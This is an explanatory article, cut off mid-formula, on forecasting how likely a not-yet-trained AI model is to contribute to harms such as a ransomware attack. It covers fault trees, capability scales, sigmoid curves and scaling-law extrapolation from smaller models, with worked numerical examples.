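# Forecasting the harm probabilities of the next AI model from the abilities of current ones

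## What is being forecast and why it is needed before training

Developers of AI models commit money, staff and computing time to a new model before anyone can test what it will be able to do. Forecasting its harm probabilities means using the abilities of existing models to estimate, at that stage, how likely the new model is to contribute to a particular harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a company. This requires a forecast of the model's general ability and an account of the steps by which that ability would lead to harm, with a probability for each step. Safety engineers have long written such accounts for reactors and spacecraft, using standard tools such as the fault tree.

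### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that combines the probabilities of small events into the probability of one unwanted outcome. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961, when engineers applied it to a missile launch control system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the method's first large-scale use on a catastrophic failure. The analyst starts from the outcome, called the top event, and works backward through its causes to basic events, which are simple enough to assign probabilities to directly. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate's output occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs does.

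Take a criminal group with little technical skill that uses an AI model to attack a company. The top event is that the group encrypts the company's main servers and can demand a ransom. Three steps have to succeed, so an AND gate joins them: the group gets into the network, reaches the main servers, and stays unnoticed long enough to encrypt them. The first step has two routes, a deceptive email to an employee or a software flaw that the model helps to exploit, and an OR gate joins those. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the email works 20% of the time and the flaw 10%, independently of each other. Then

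P(entry) = 1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.28

If the group, once inside, has a 30% chance of reaching the servers, and from there a 25% chance of staying unnoticed, the top event has a probability of

0.28 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.021

or about 2% per attempt. To turn that into expected damage per year, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the probability of the whole sequence by how often someone sets it off and by the size of the resulting harm.

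The output of an AND gate can't be more likely than its least likely input. Even if a new model made entry and movement through the network certain, the overall probability would rise only to 25% unless the model also helped the group hide. A forecaster therefore cares most about abilities that affect the hardest step, and much less about further gains on steps that already succeed.

A fault tree also covers only the failures the analyst puts in it, so a low probability at the top means only that the routes the analyst thought of are unlikely. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that the faults in a tree are the ones the analyst judges realistic, and that they do not exhaust the ways a system can fail. This may be tolerable for a valve or a pump, but Jackson and colleagues think the method is a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, because classical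 risk assessment assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance, while large language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

### One capability level behind several probabilities

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, or if the steps are independent. NASA gives a standard example of failed independence, in which a system uses several identical valves as backups for one another and a single manufacturing defect disables them all. In the ransom example, the steps share an AI model, and a model that writes more convincing emails will probably also be better at finding software flaws and covering the group's tracks.

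Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

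This justifies summarising a model's general ability in a single number, the capability level, written θ. The statistics come from educational testing, where item response theory estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to put all the models on one scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high setting, is at 2.65. The zero point is arbitrary, set at the difficulty of one easy benchmark. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, warns that θ is defined by the chosen statistical model and is not the same as the share of questions a model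 gets right.

With θ in hand, each basic event gets a capability-conditioned probability, p(θ): the probability that the event happens, given that the AI model has capability level θ. For the ransom example, writing the four basic events in order,

P(top event | θ) = [1 − (1 − p₁(θ)) × (1 − p₂(θ))] × p₃(θ) × p₄(θ)

Some basic events, such as whether anybody at the company watches the network at night, hardly change with θ, and a fixed probability is enough for them. For the rest, the uncertainty that remains once θ is fixed is mostly local chance, such as how careful a particular employee happens to be. This makes it easier to defend treating the steps as independent, though independence is still an assumption. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which uses the same statistics on tests of mathematical proof, notes that independence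 given ability is doubtful for some AI benchmarks too.

When θ is itself a forecast, the correct procedure is to run the whole tree at each plausible θ and then average the results. Suppose a forecaster thinks a coming model is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% chance of success at each of three required steps, or strong, with a 70% chance at each. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.1% for a weak model and 34.3% for a strong one, which averages to 17.2%. Averaging first gives a 40% chance per step and only a 6.4% chance of completing all three. That figure is too low because it treats the steps as independent, when a model that is weak or strong at one step is the same at the others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

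### From a training plan to a probability of harm

For a model that does not exist yet, the whole estimate is a chain of four links:

planned inputs → capability level → test score → probability of a step → probability of the top event

**Planned inputs to capability.** Before training, a developer knows roughly how much computation and data it will use and when it hopes to release the model. The crudest way to predict θ from these plans is to extend a trend over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale. A scaling law uses the computation and data directly. It is a formula, fitted to already trained models, that relates some measure of performance to model size, data or computation. The best-known scaling laws predict training loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next fragment of text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as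 computation grows, with each tenfold increase shrinking the avoidable part of the loss by about the same proportion.

A smooth loss curve alone does not show which tasks the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over a very large body of text, nearly all of which has nothing to do with breaking into a network, so a small, steady fall in loss is compatible with a large change in that skill or no change. On long tasks, a modest improvement in accuracy per step can greatly raise the success rate. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 200, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about six in ten. Developers also keep training the model after this first stage, for instance by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and they give it tools. The original loss curve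 covers neither. The first link as a whole fails when the plan changes midway, or when a new training method produces more ability from the same computation than earlier methods did.

**Capability to test score.** Here the usual tool is the sigmoid curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the success rate on a task as capability rises:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The midpoint b is the capability level at which the model succeeds half the time. The steepness a sets how quickly success goes from rare to common around that point. Ho and colleagues chose this shape because a test distinguishes between models only in the middle range of capability, between the level where they all fail and the level where they all pass. They also note that real scores roughly follow this shape as computation increases and as time passes. The curve needs adjusting for tests that can be passed partly by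 guessing, since random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test.

A task on their scale might have b = 3 and a = 5, values picked for illustration. A model with θ = 1.95 would succeed at it 0.5% of the time. A year of progress at 0.55 units would bring its successor to 2.5 and a success rate of 7.6%, which a company might still regard as failure. The same amount of progress the following year would bring the success rate to 56%. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from having to guess where the steep part of the curve begins while models are still on the flat part at the bottom. Ho and colleagues faced a form of this problem with the newest and hardest benchmarks. They had few good scores to fit, and they suspect that their method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

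This link can also fail because one number hides specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its θ predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. How much this matters depends on why scores on different tests move together, which is still unsettled. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single general dimension captures about half the variation in benchmark scores. It suggests that either one underlying ability drives all the scores, or developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. The post slightly favours the second explanation, on evidence it describes as weak. If that explanation is right, a developer could raise one dangerous skill well above its model's general level, and a forecast based on θ would miss it.

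Forecasters have to convert a test score into p(θ), the probability of success, for a real step outside the test. The curve for the real step may well be a sigmoid like the test's, but its midpoint may differ. In the method of Murray and colleagues, experts make the conversion by estimating how likely an attacker is to succeed given a certain benchmark result. This can go wrong because a test usually leaves out much of what determines whether a real attack succeeds, including the attacker's behaviour and choice of target. Touzet and colleagues make the general point that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot replace its output.

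The last link is the fault tree, which combines the step probabilities into a probability for the top event. It gives a wrong answer if it omits a route to the harm or treats the steps as independent when they all depend on the same model.

### Why not wait until the model exists

A developer that waits until training is over can drop the first link, because testers can then run the model on the benchmarks and score it. These scores still contain errors, since tests are finite and testers may fail to draw out the model's best performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a θ for each model on the market to build a price index, found that the error in those estimates varied widely across models. A forecast made before training inherits all of these errors, because it relies on measurements of earlier models, and it adds uncertainty about what training will produce. Engineers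 are in a similar position when their design exists only on paper. NASA advises them to bracket the failure probability with data from comparable or older components, and an AI developer can use data from its previous models in the same way.

A good forecast would let a company build and test safeguards before it trains a model. Filters against dangerous requests, security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model, and rules about who may use it can take months to put in place. If they aren't ready, the company may have to slow down after the model exists, as OpenAI did with a model named Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI uses that label for, among other things, a model that can devise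 and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed development until the right safeguards were in place.

A trained model can also be dangerous before its release, because employees and other software inside the company can use it and a thief can steal it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, promises adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" threshold, but requires them during development for models at the "Critical" threshold, whatever the plans for release. A test just before release would therefore come too late for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days after the Astra announcement, states that the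 risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Further training will change the model after that documentation is written, so part of the documentation has to be a forecast.

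Companies already estimate probabilities of harm, but later in development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes risk modelling that informs its evaluations before deployment and includes estimates of severity and probability for cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 recommend assessments of systemic risk but largely leave the method open. To make such estimates before training, a developer can use the same tree and curves but has to replace the measured θ with a range of forecast values.

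## How an error in forecast capability changes the fault-tree estimate

How much an error in the forecast of θ matters depends on where the model sits on each step's sigmoid curve. In the earlier task, two years of progress raised the success rate from 0.5% to 7.6% and then to 56%. The first year multiplied the rate by about 15 and added about 7 percentage points, while the second multiplied it by about 7 and added about 48. An error in θ equal to one year's progress can therefore change the estimate for a single step by amounts like these, and the fault tree compounds that error with the errors in the other steps.

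### A single step

For a sigmoid curve with steepness a and midpoint b, the slope, meaning the change in p for a small change in θ, works out as

dp/dθ = a × p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the slope peaks at the midpoint, where it equals a/4. With a = 2, an error of 0.1 in θ moves the probability by about 5 percentage points at the midpoint, but by only 0.2 of a point where p is 1%.

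Dividing the slope by p gives the proportional change:

(dp/dθ) / p = a × (1 − p)

The proportional change in p per unit of θ is largest far below the midpoint, where 1 − p is close to 1. In that range, p grows almost exponentially, and each extra unit of θ multiplies it by nearly e^a, which is 7.4 for a = 2 and 148 for a = 5. As p approaches 1, the proportional and absolute changes both approach zero.

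Both formulas hold for small errors. Overestimating θ by any amount δ multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by exactly e^(aδ), wherever the model is on the curve.

The forecaster may also get the curve's midpoint b or steepness a wrong. Since p depends on θ and b only through their difference, setting b half a unit too high has the same effect on that step as setting θ half a unit too low. An error in steepness changes p by a proportion of (θ − b)(1 − p) per unit of a. This proportion is zero at the midpoint and grows in size as θ falls further below it.

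### AND gates and OR gates

If the steps under an AND gate are independent once θ is fixed, the probability P of the gate's output is the product of the step probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the proportional changes add:

(dP/dθ) / P = a₁(1 − p₁) + a₂(1 − p₂) + … + aₙ(1 − pₙ)

A step that AI does not affect adds zero to the sum. Three steps with a = 2, all far below their midpoints, add up to nearly 6, so raising θ by one unit can multiply the top event's probability by as much as 400.

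For an OR gate, the exact slope is

dP/dθ = (1 − P) × (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ)

When every route is unlikely, P is close to the sum of the route probabilities. The proportional change in P is then roughly the average of the routes' proportional changes, weighted by each route's share of the total. A given proportional change therefore affects P most when it occurs in the most likely route. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023) works through a tree for a failing seal with two branches, whose probabilities are about one in a million and three in a trillion. If the rarer branch became a thousand times more likely, the total would rise by only 0.3%.

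With AI the weights can shift quickly. Suppose one route has a 1% chance today and a steepness of 1, and another has a 0.1% chance and a steepness of 6. The weighted average steepness is about 1.5, so one more unit of θ would be expected to raise the total from 1.1% to 4.7%. The actual total is 31%, because the second route rises to 29% and becomes the more likely of the two. The OR-gate rule is accurate only for errors small enough to leave each route's share of the total roughly unchanged.

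### A three-step example

In this example, all the numbers are invented. A harm requires three steps, each with steepness 2, and their midpoints are 1, 1.5 and 2. The best current model is at θ = 0. The last two columns of the table give the range of the top event's probability if θ turns out half a unit lower or higher than the value in the first column.

| θ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Top event | Range for an error of 0.5 | Ratio of high to low |
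|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.01% | 0.0006% to 0.15% | 266 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 12% | 4.7% | 0.15% | 0.01% to 1.6% | 158 |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 1.6% | 0.15% to 9.8% | 65 |
| 1.5 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 9.8% | 1.6% to 32% | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 32% | 9.8% to 61% | 6 |

If the forecast for the next model is θ = 1, the central estimate of the probability of harm is 1.6%, about 160 times today's figure. With an error of up to half a unit in either direction, the estimate ranges from 0.15% to 9.8%, a 65-fold difference. The probabilities of the individual steps vary far less. For the hardest step, the probability ranges from 4.7% to 27%, less than a sixfold difference.

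The range is wide partly because an error in θ shifts the probabilities of all three steps in the same direction. If θ were known but the three midpoints had independent errors of about half a unit each, those errors would tend to partly cancel. By the small-error rule, the typical error in the top event's probability would then be a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 8 for a half-unit error in θ.

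The claim that estimates are unstable near a capability threshold can refer to proportional or absolute changes, as the table shows. Around θ = 0.5, an error of half a unit either way changes the estimated probability 158-fold, but by less than 2 percentage points. Around θ = 2, the same error changes it only sixfold, but by 51 points. The estimate is least stable in proportional terms well below the threshold and in absolute terms on the steep part of the curve. For the harm as a whole, the curve is steepest at about θ = 2.2, above the midpoints of all three steps, because the product of the steps' probabilities cannot rise fast until the hardest step is fairly likely.

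Whether the relative or absolute change in the estimate matters more depends on the decision. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper cites the US aviation regulator's requirement that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. If AI developers had to meet a limit anywhere near that strict, a 158-fold error could determine whether they met it, even though the estimate changes by less than 2 percentage points. A company working out how much a particular defence is worth needs to know the expected damage in money, which an error in θ changes most where the curve is steep.

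### Why the tree has to run at each θ before averaging

Suppose the forecaster considers θ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 equally likely. The average probability of the top event is then 3.9%, about 2.4 times the central estimate from running the tree once at θ = 1. The average is higher because raising θ to 1.5 increases the probability far more than lowering it to 0.5 reduces it. The θ = 1.5 case accounts for 85% of the average.

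Averaging each step before multiplying fails here too, as it did in the earlier example of a model that might be weak or strong. The step averages are 50%, 30% and 15%, and their product is 2.1%, little more than half the correct figure. For two steps, the size of the gap is

average of p₁p₂ = (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

Whenever both steps of an AND gate get easier as θ rises, their probabilities have a positive covariance, so multiplying the average probabilities underestimates the probability that both steps succeed.

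NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments, illustrates this error with a system that fails only if two valves both fail. Analysts estimate both failure rates from the same records, so if the records make one valve look too reliable, they do the same for the other. Multiplying the two average rates therefore underestimates the average probability that both valves fail by the variance of the shared rate. NUREG-1855 adds that the underestimate is particularly large when more than two events share the uncertain quantity, or when that quantity is very uncertain. Both are often true of forecasts for an AI model that has not been trained yet.

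In a simulation, the remedy is to draw θ, the quantity the events share, once per run and use that value for every event that depends on it. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) gives the underlying principle that two events linked only through a common source become independent once the state of that source is known. Until then, an analyst needs their joint probability and cannot simply multiply their separate probabilities.

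Ignoring the correlation can also remove a route from the analysis. Large trees contain so many combinations of events that analysts usually delete those with probabilities below some cutoff, and NRC warns that a combination may fall below it only because the analyst multiplied the probabilities of correlated events as if they were independent. In AI forecasting, the choice of θ can cause a similar error. If the cutoff were 0.1%, an analyst who pruned the tree at today's θ would delete the three-step harm, which has a probability of 0.01% now and 9.8% at θ = 1.5. Analysts should therefore prune at the highest plausible θ.

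Earthquake engineers already evaluate fault trees separately at each level of ground motion. *Probabilistic safety assessment for seismic events* (1993), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, starts with a curve for each component that gives its chance of failure at each strength of ground motion. Analysts divide the possible ground motions into bands, calculate the accident probabilities for each band as though an earthquake of that strength had happened, and then weight the results by how likely each band is. The guide cautions that ignoring the correlation between components can sometimes badly understate the risk, while treating similar components as certain to fail together can overstate it.

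The IAEA guide also includes a check that AI forecasters could adopt. If the contribution to risk is still rising at the strongest earthquake considered, the range is too narrow, and the analyst has to add stronger earthquakes until the contributions peak and fall. The three equally likely forecasts fail this check because the highest contributes the most. Suppose the forecaster widens the range to θ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with probabilities of 5%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 5%. The average becomes 4.7%, and the contributions peak at 1.5 and decline at 2. The top value still contributes a third of the total, even though it has only a 5% chance of being right.

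The analogy with earthquakes is limited because a reactor may experience many earthquakes of different strengths, but a given AI model has one θ, which the forecaster doesn't know. This matters when attackers try repeatedly. Suppose they make 100 attempts with the same model, independent of one another once θ is fixed, and the three forecasts are again equally likely. The chance of at least one success is 14% at θ = 0.5, 80% at θ = 1 and almost 100% at θ = 1.5, which averages to 65%. A forecaster who instead applied the average probability of 3.9% to all 100 attempts would get 98%. A fixed safety margin in one direction can't correct for averaging too early, because the error makes an AND gate's output look too unlikely but makes success in repeated attempts, which work like an OR gate, look too likely.

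### What tests below the threshold leave open

So far we have treated the curves as known and only θ as uncertain. In practice, forecasters have to infer each step's curve from models that mostly fail at that step.

Suppose testers give the best current model 50 attempts at a step and it fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of failing all 50, so the test rules out only rates above about 6%. The true rate could be 5.8% or 0.1%. With a steepness of 2, the midpoint is about 1.4 units away in the first case and 3.5 in the second. At the yearly rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, models would reach the midpoint nearly four years later in the second case.

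Even an exact measurement of today's success rate would leave the steepness of the curve, a, unknown. Two curves, one with a = 1 and the other with a = 6, can both give 2% for the current model. If θ rises by one unit, the first gives 5% and the second 89%. If a harm required three such steps, its probability today would be 8 in a million on either curve. After the one-unit rise, it would be about 0.015% on the first curve and 71% on the second.

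Results from an older model are of limited help in choosing between the two curves. For a model half a unit weaker than the current one, the shallow curve predicts a 1.2% success rate and the steep one 0.1%. The older model would therefore have a 54% chance of failing all of 50 attempts on the shallow curve and a 95% chance on the steep one, so a score of zero is weak evidence either way. With 500 attempts, testers could usually tell the two curves apart, and there are other ways to measure very low success rates. But this inference assumes that the real curve is a sigmoid, equally steep near the top and near the bottom, and testing only near the bottom cannot confirm that.

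Scaling laws have a related problem. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes performance as a series of straight lines on logarithmic axes, joined at bends called breaks. On a task of adding four-digit numbers, the break came at a training-set size of about 415, but the fitted curve predicted later performance accurately only when the fit included runs with a size of at least 720. The paper concludes that if a break is sharp enough, earlier points give limited information about what follows, even with unlimited training runs. It also gives cases where points from before a break improve the forecast.

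The later paper *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. Its formula has one parameter for how sharp a break is and another for how much the slope changes there. A gradual break bends the curve well before the break, so a forecaster with precise enough measurements can detect it in advance. A sharp break leaves the earlier stretch almost straight and so gives much less warning.

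The top of the curve is also out of sight. A step's success rate may level off below 100%, for instance because some companies have a defence that works however capable the attacker's model is. To allow for this, replace the 1 in the numerator of the sigmoid with a ceiling c:

p(θ) = c / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Far below the midpoint, the success rate is almost exactly c × e^(a(θ − b)), so a lower midpoint can offset a lower ceiling. With a = 2, a curve with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 3 gives a success rate of 0.25% at θ = 0 and 1.8% at θ = 1. A curve with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 2.65 gives the same rounded figures. Distinguishing the two curves at θ = 1 would take more than a million attempts, but at θ = 5 the first gives 98% and the second 50%.

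Evidence about the ceiling has to come from studying the defences. Murray and colleagues ask their experts which defensive measures stay effective however capable AI becomes. Ceilings multiply under an AND gate, so if three steps each level off at a probability of 80%, the probability of the top event can't exceed about 51%.

A forecaster who fits one curve and reports only its prediction hides this uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes the same criticism of scaling-law forecasts. It accepts that single fitted curves often predict well, but notes that extrapolations are inherently uncertain and proposes a method that reports the uncertainty along with the prediction. The equivalent for a fault tree is to carry forward every combination of steepness, midpoint and ceiling that fits the test results, weighted by plausibility.

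### Very steep curves

As the steepness a grows without limit, the sigmoid turns into a switch: the step always fails when θ is below b and always succeeds when θ is above it. The expected probability of the step is then simply the chance that the model crosses the threshold:

average of p(θ) = probability that θ > b

Suppose the forecast for θ is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the three steps are now switches, with thresholds at the same midpoints as before. The model's chances of passing the thresholds are 50%, 16% and 2.3%. The top event happens if and only if the model passes the highest threshold, so its probability is 2.3%. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.18%, which is too low by a factor of about 13. Under an OR gate, only the lowest threshold would matter, and the top event's probability would be 50%.

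In this limit the estimate depends on the forecast for θ and the position of the threshold, not on the exact steepness of the curve. If the threshold b is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around 2, the chance that θ exceeds it rises from 2.3% to 7.9%, so the forecaster needs to know more about where the curve begins to rise.

A curve counts as very steep when it rises over a range much narrower than the uncertainty in θ. A sigmoid goes from 10% to 90% over a distance of 4.4/a, which is 2.2 units for a = 2 and 0.22 units for a = 20. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the second is close to a switch and the first is nothing like one. (How steep the curves for real tasks are is a separate, disputed question.)

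In this case, the harm is either impossible with the new model or certain once someone attempts it, so the 2.3% average measures only the forecaster's uncertainty about which is true. A developer might respond to that uncertainty quite differently than to a model known to succeed in 2.3% of attempts, for example by paying for more tests to locate the threshold.

### Ways of reporting the result

The simplest way to report the uncertainty is as an interval. In the three-step example with a = 2, a forecast of θ between 0.5 and 1.5 gives a top-event probability between 0.15% and 9.8%. Because this probability always rises with θ, running the tree at the two ends of the forecast is enough to find the interval. An interval doesn't require anyone to judge how likely each value of θ is, which helps when nobody has a good basis for doing so. But it gives no average, and an analyst cannot carry it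 properly through a larger calculation. NRC accepts intervals for its least demanding category of analysis but recommends probability distributions for most of its decisions.

Some engineers report only the cautious end of the range. NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) contrasts this approach with a probabilistic one, using a backup battery as the example. A conservative analysis treats the battery as empty once it passes a fixed limit with a built-in safety margin. A probabilistic analysis gives several limits, including one at which the battery has a 5% chance of being empty and another at which it has a 95% chance. Reporting only the 9.8% for the AI example would be the conservative choice. It is simple, but a reader can't tell whether 9.8% is likely or remote, and the true value could still be higher if the curves are wrong.

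A scenario report lists the result at each of several capability levels: 0.15% if θ is 0.5, 1.6% if it is 1, and 9.8% if it is 1.5. The report stays useful after training because readers can look up the matching result once testers have measured the new model. However, it doesn't give the probability of each scenario unless the forecaster adds it, and without these probabilities readers may treat the middle scenario as the answer.

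To get a full distribution, the analyst runs a simulation. Each run draws one value of θ and one plausible curve for each step, calculates every step's probability from that same θ, and combines them through the tree. The results of thousands of runs approximate the distribution of the top event's probability. With the curves held fixed and θ drawn from the normal distribution above, the three-step example has a median of 1.6%, a mean of 5.1% and a 90% range from 0.03% to 23%. The simulation also gives a 16% chance that the probability of the harm exceeds 10%, which neither of the simpler formats can provide. After 10,000 runs, the standard error of the mean is less than 0.1 of a percentage point, and more runs would reduce it further but would not correct a bad forecast of θ.

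If one number must represent the whole distribution, NRC prefers the mean for comparison with its safety limits, while noting that it leaves out much of the information. The mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles in typical reactor studies and at about the 72nd in the AI example. The median would be a poor substitute for estimating expected damage, since it does not reflect how bad the upper part of the range is. The IAEA guide calls a point estimate of earthquake risk "almost meaningless" without a measure of its variability.

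In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. For each model, they estimated annual damage as a distribution in three scenarios: without AI, with the AI systems of the time, and with a system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks they used. They drew all the inputs for each simulation run from the same expert, so that someone optimistic about one step stayed optimistic about the others. The human experts disagreed more about the effect of AI as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems, which forecasts are usually about. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. According to the methodology paper, the approach also probably understates total damage where rare attacks do extreme damage, because the experts'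 ranges describe uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of outcomes.

For a model that does not exist yet, the best choice seems to be the same combination of a distribution for the top event at each capability level and a separately stated probability for each level. A reader who disagrees with the forecast of θ can then change those probabilities and keep the rest of the analysis. The developer can do the same when training ends and testers measure θ.

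## Predicting a large model from smaller models of the same design

Before training a large model, a developer can train several small ones with the same architecture, data mix and training method, and extrapolate from their results to the large one. Such a series is called a training ladder, and each model in it is a rung. Because the rungs differ in little but scale, those with lower loss are generally more capable, so loss can stand in for the capability level θ.

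### From small models to a predicted score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used a ladder of 16 smaller models to forecast the task performance of two large ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller models covered every combination of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four lengths of training. Together they took about 1% of the computation used for the two large models.

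The first step is to fit a formula for loss to the rungs:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The first term shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, while E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The computation C is roughly 6ND. If a developer raises N and D in a fixed proportion and the two exponents are equal, the formula reduces to L(C) = E + λ × C^(−η). Bhagia and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers to the test questions, so L is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability.

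The second step is to fit accuracy to loss with a sigmoid curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

The value of a is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the fitted curve gives 36% accuracy at a loss of 1.0, 48% at 0.8 and 65% at 0.6. At very high loss it levels off at 26%, about the accuracy of random guessing among four options. To forecast the large model's accuracy, the developer puts the model's planned N and D into the loss formula, then puts the resulting loss into the accuracy curve.

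Over eight multiple-choice tests, the two-step forecasts had an average error of about 4 percentage points. When Bhagia and colleagues forecast accuracy from N and D in a single step, the average error was over 30 points. The two-step forecasts came within about 2 points on four of the tests, including MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was 10 points too low. The predicted loss was 7% too high, and converting it to accuracy made the error larger.

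An error of 0.05 in loss can move the forecast by about 4.5 points on MMLU, where the steepness k is 4.8, and by about 11.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning where k is 12.7. The HellaSwag forecasts were still good because the loss on that test was easy to predict. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's computation from 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

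All these results are for a format in which the model rates each possible answer separately and the most likely one counts as its choice. If the question lists the options and the model has to reply with a letter, models as small as the rungs often do no better than chance. In the two large models, accuracy in the letter format stayed at chance early in training, then rose rapidly, then grew steadily, and no single sigmoid fitted the whole pattern. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the final MMLU scores in this format to within half a point. But they needed results from as far as halfway through the 7-billion model's own training and a quarter of the way through the 13-billion model's, which is too late to help decide whether to start training.

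### The forecast for GPT-4

An early forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, and the prediction was accurate. It also predicted a skill, the pass rate on a set of Python programming problems called HumanEval, from models with at most one thousandth of the computation. The formula was

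−(average of log pass rate over the problems) = α × C^(−k)

If the right-hand side falls from 2 to 1, the typical pass rate rises from 14% to 37%.

OpenAI recorded the HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI published in detail. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

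The formula covered only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. Its success is therefore weak evidence that such a formula can predict skills small models lack altogether, which are often the ones that matter for a harm forecast.

### How often a simple law holds

Forecasts of average performance can be much better than forecasts for single tests. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They related the error rate on tests to loss:

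error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on one of the collections, the predicted average error rate over 17 tests was within 0.05% of the true value, and the prediction took a twentieth of the computation needed to train the model. On HellaSwag alone, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. An accurate average is of limited use for a fault tree, because a basic event usually depends on a particular skill.

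Gadre and colleagues had chosen the 17 tests from a set of 46 because a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance on each. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same models and looked at all 46, which include well-known tests such as HellaSwag and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They checked whether scores followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss, for example

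score = a × e^(cL) + b

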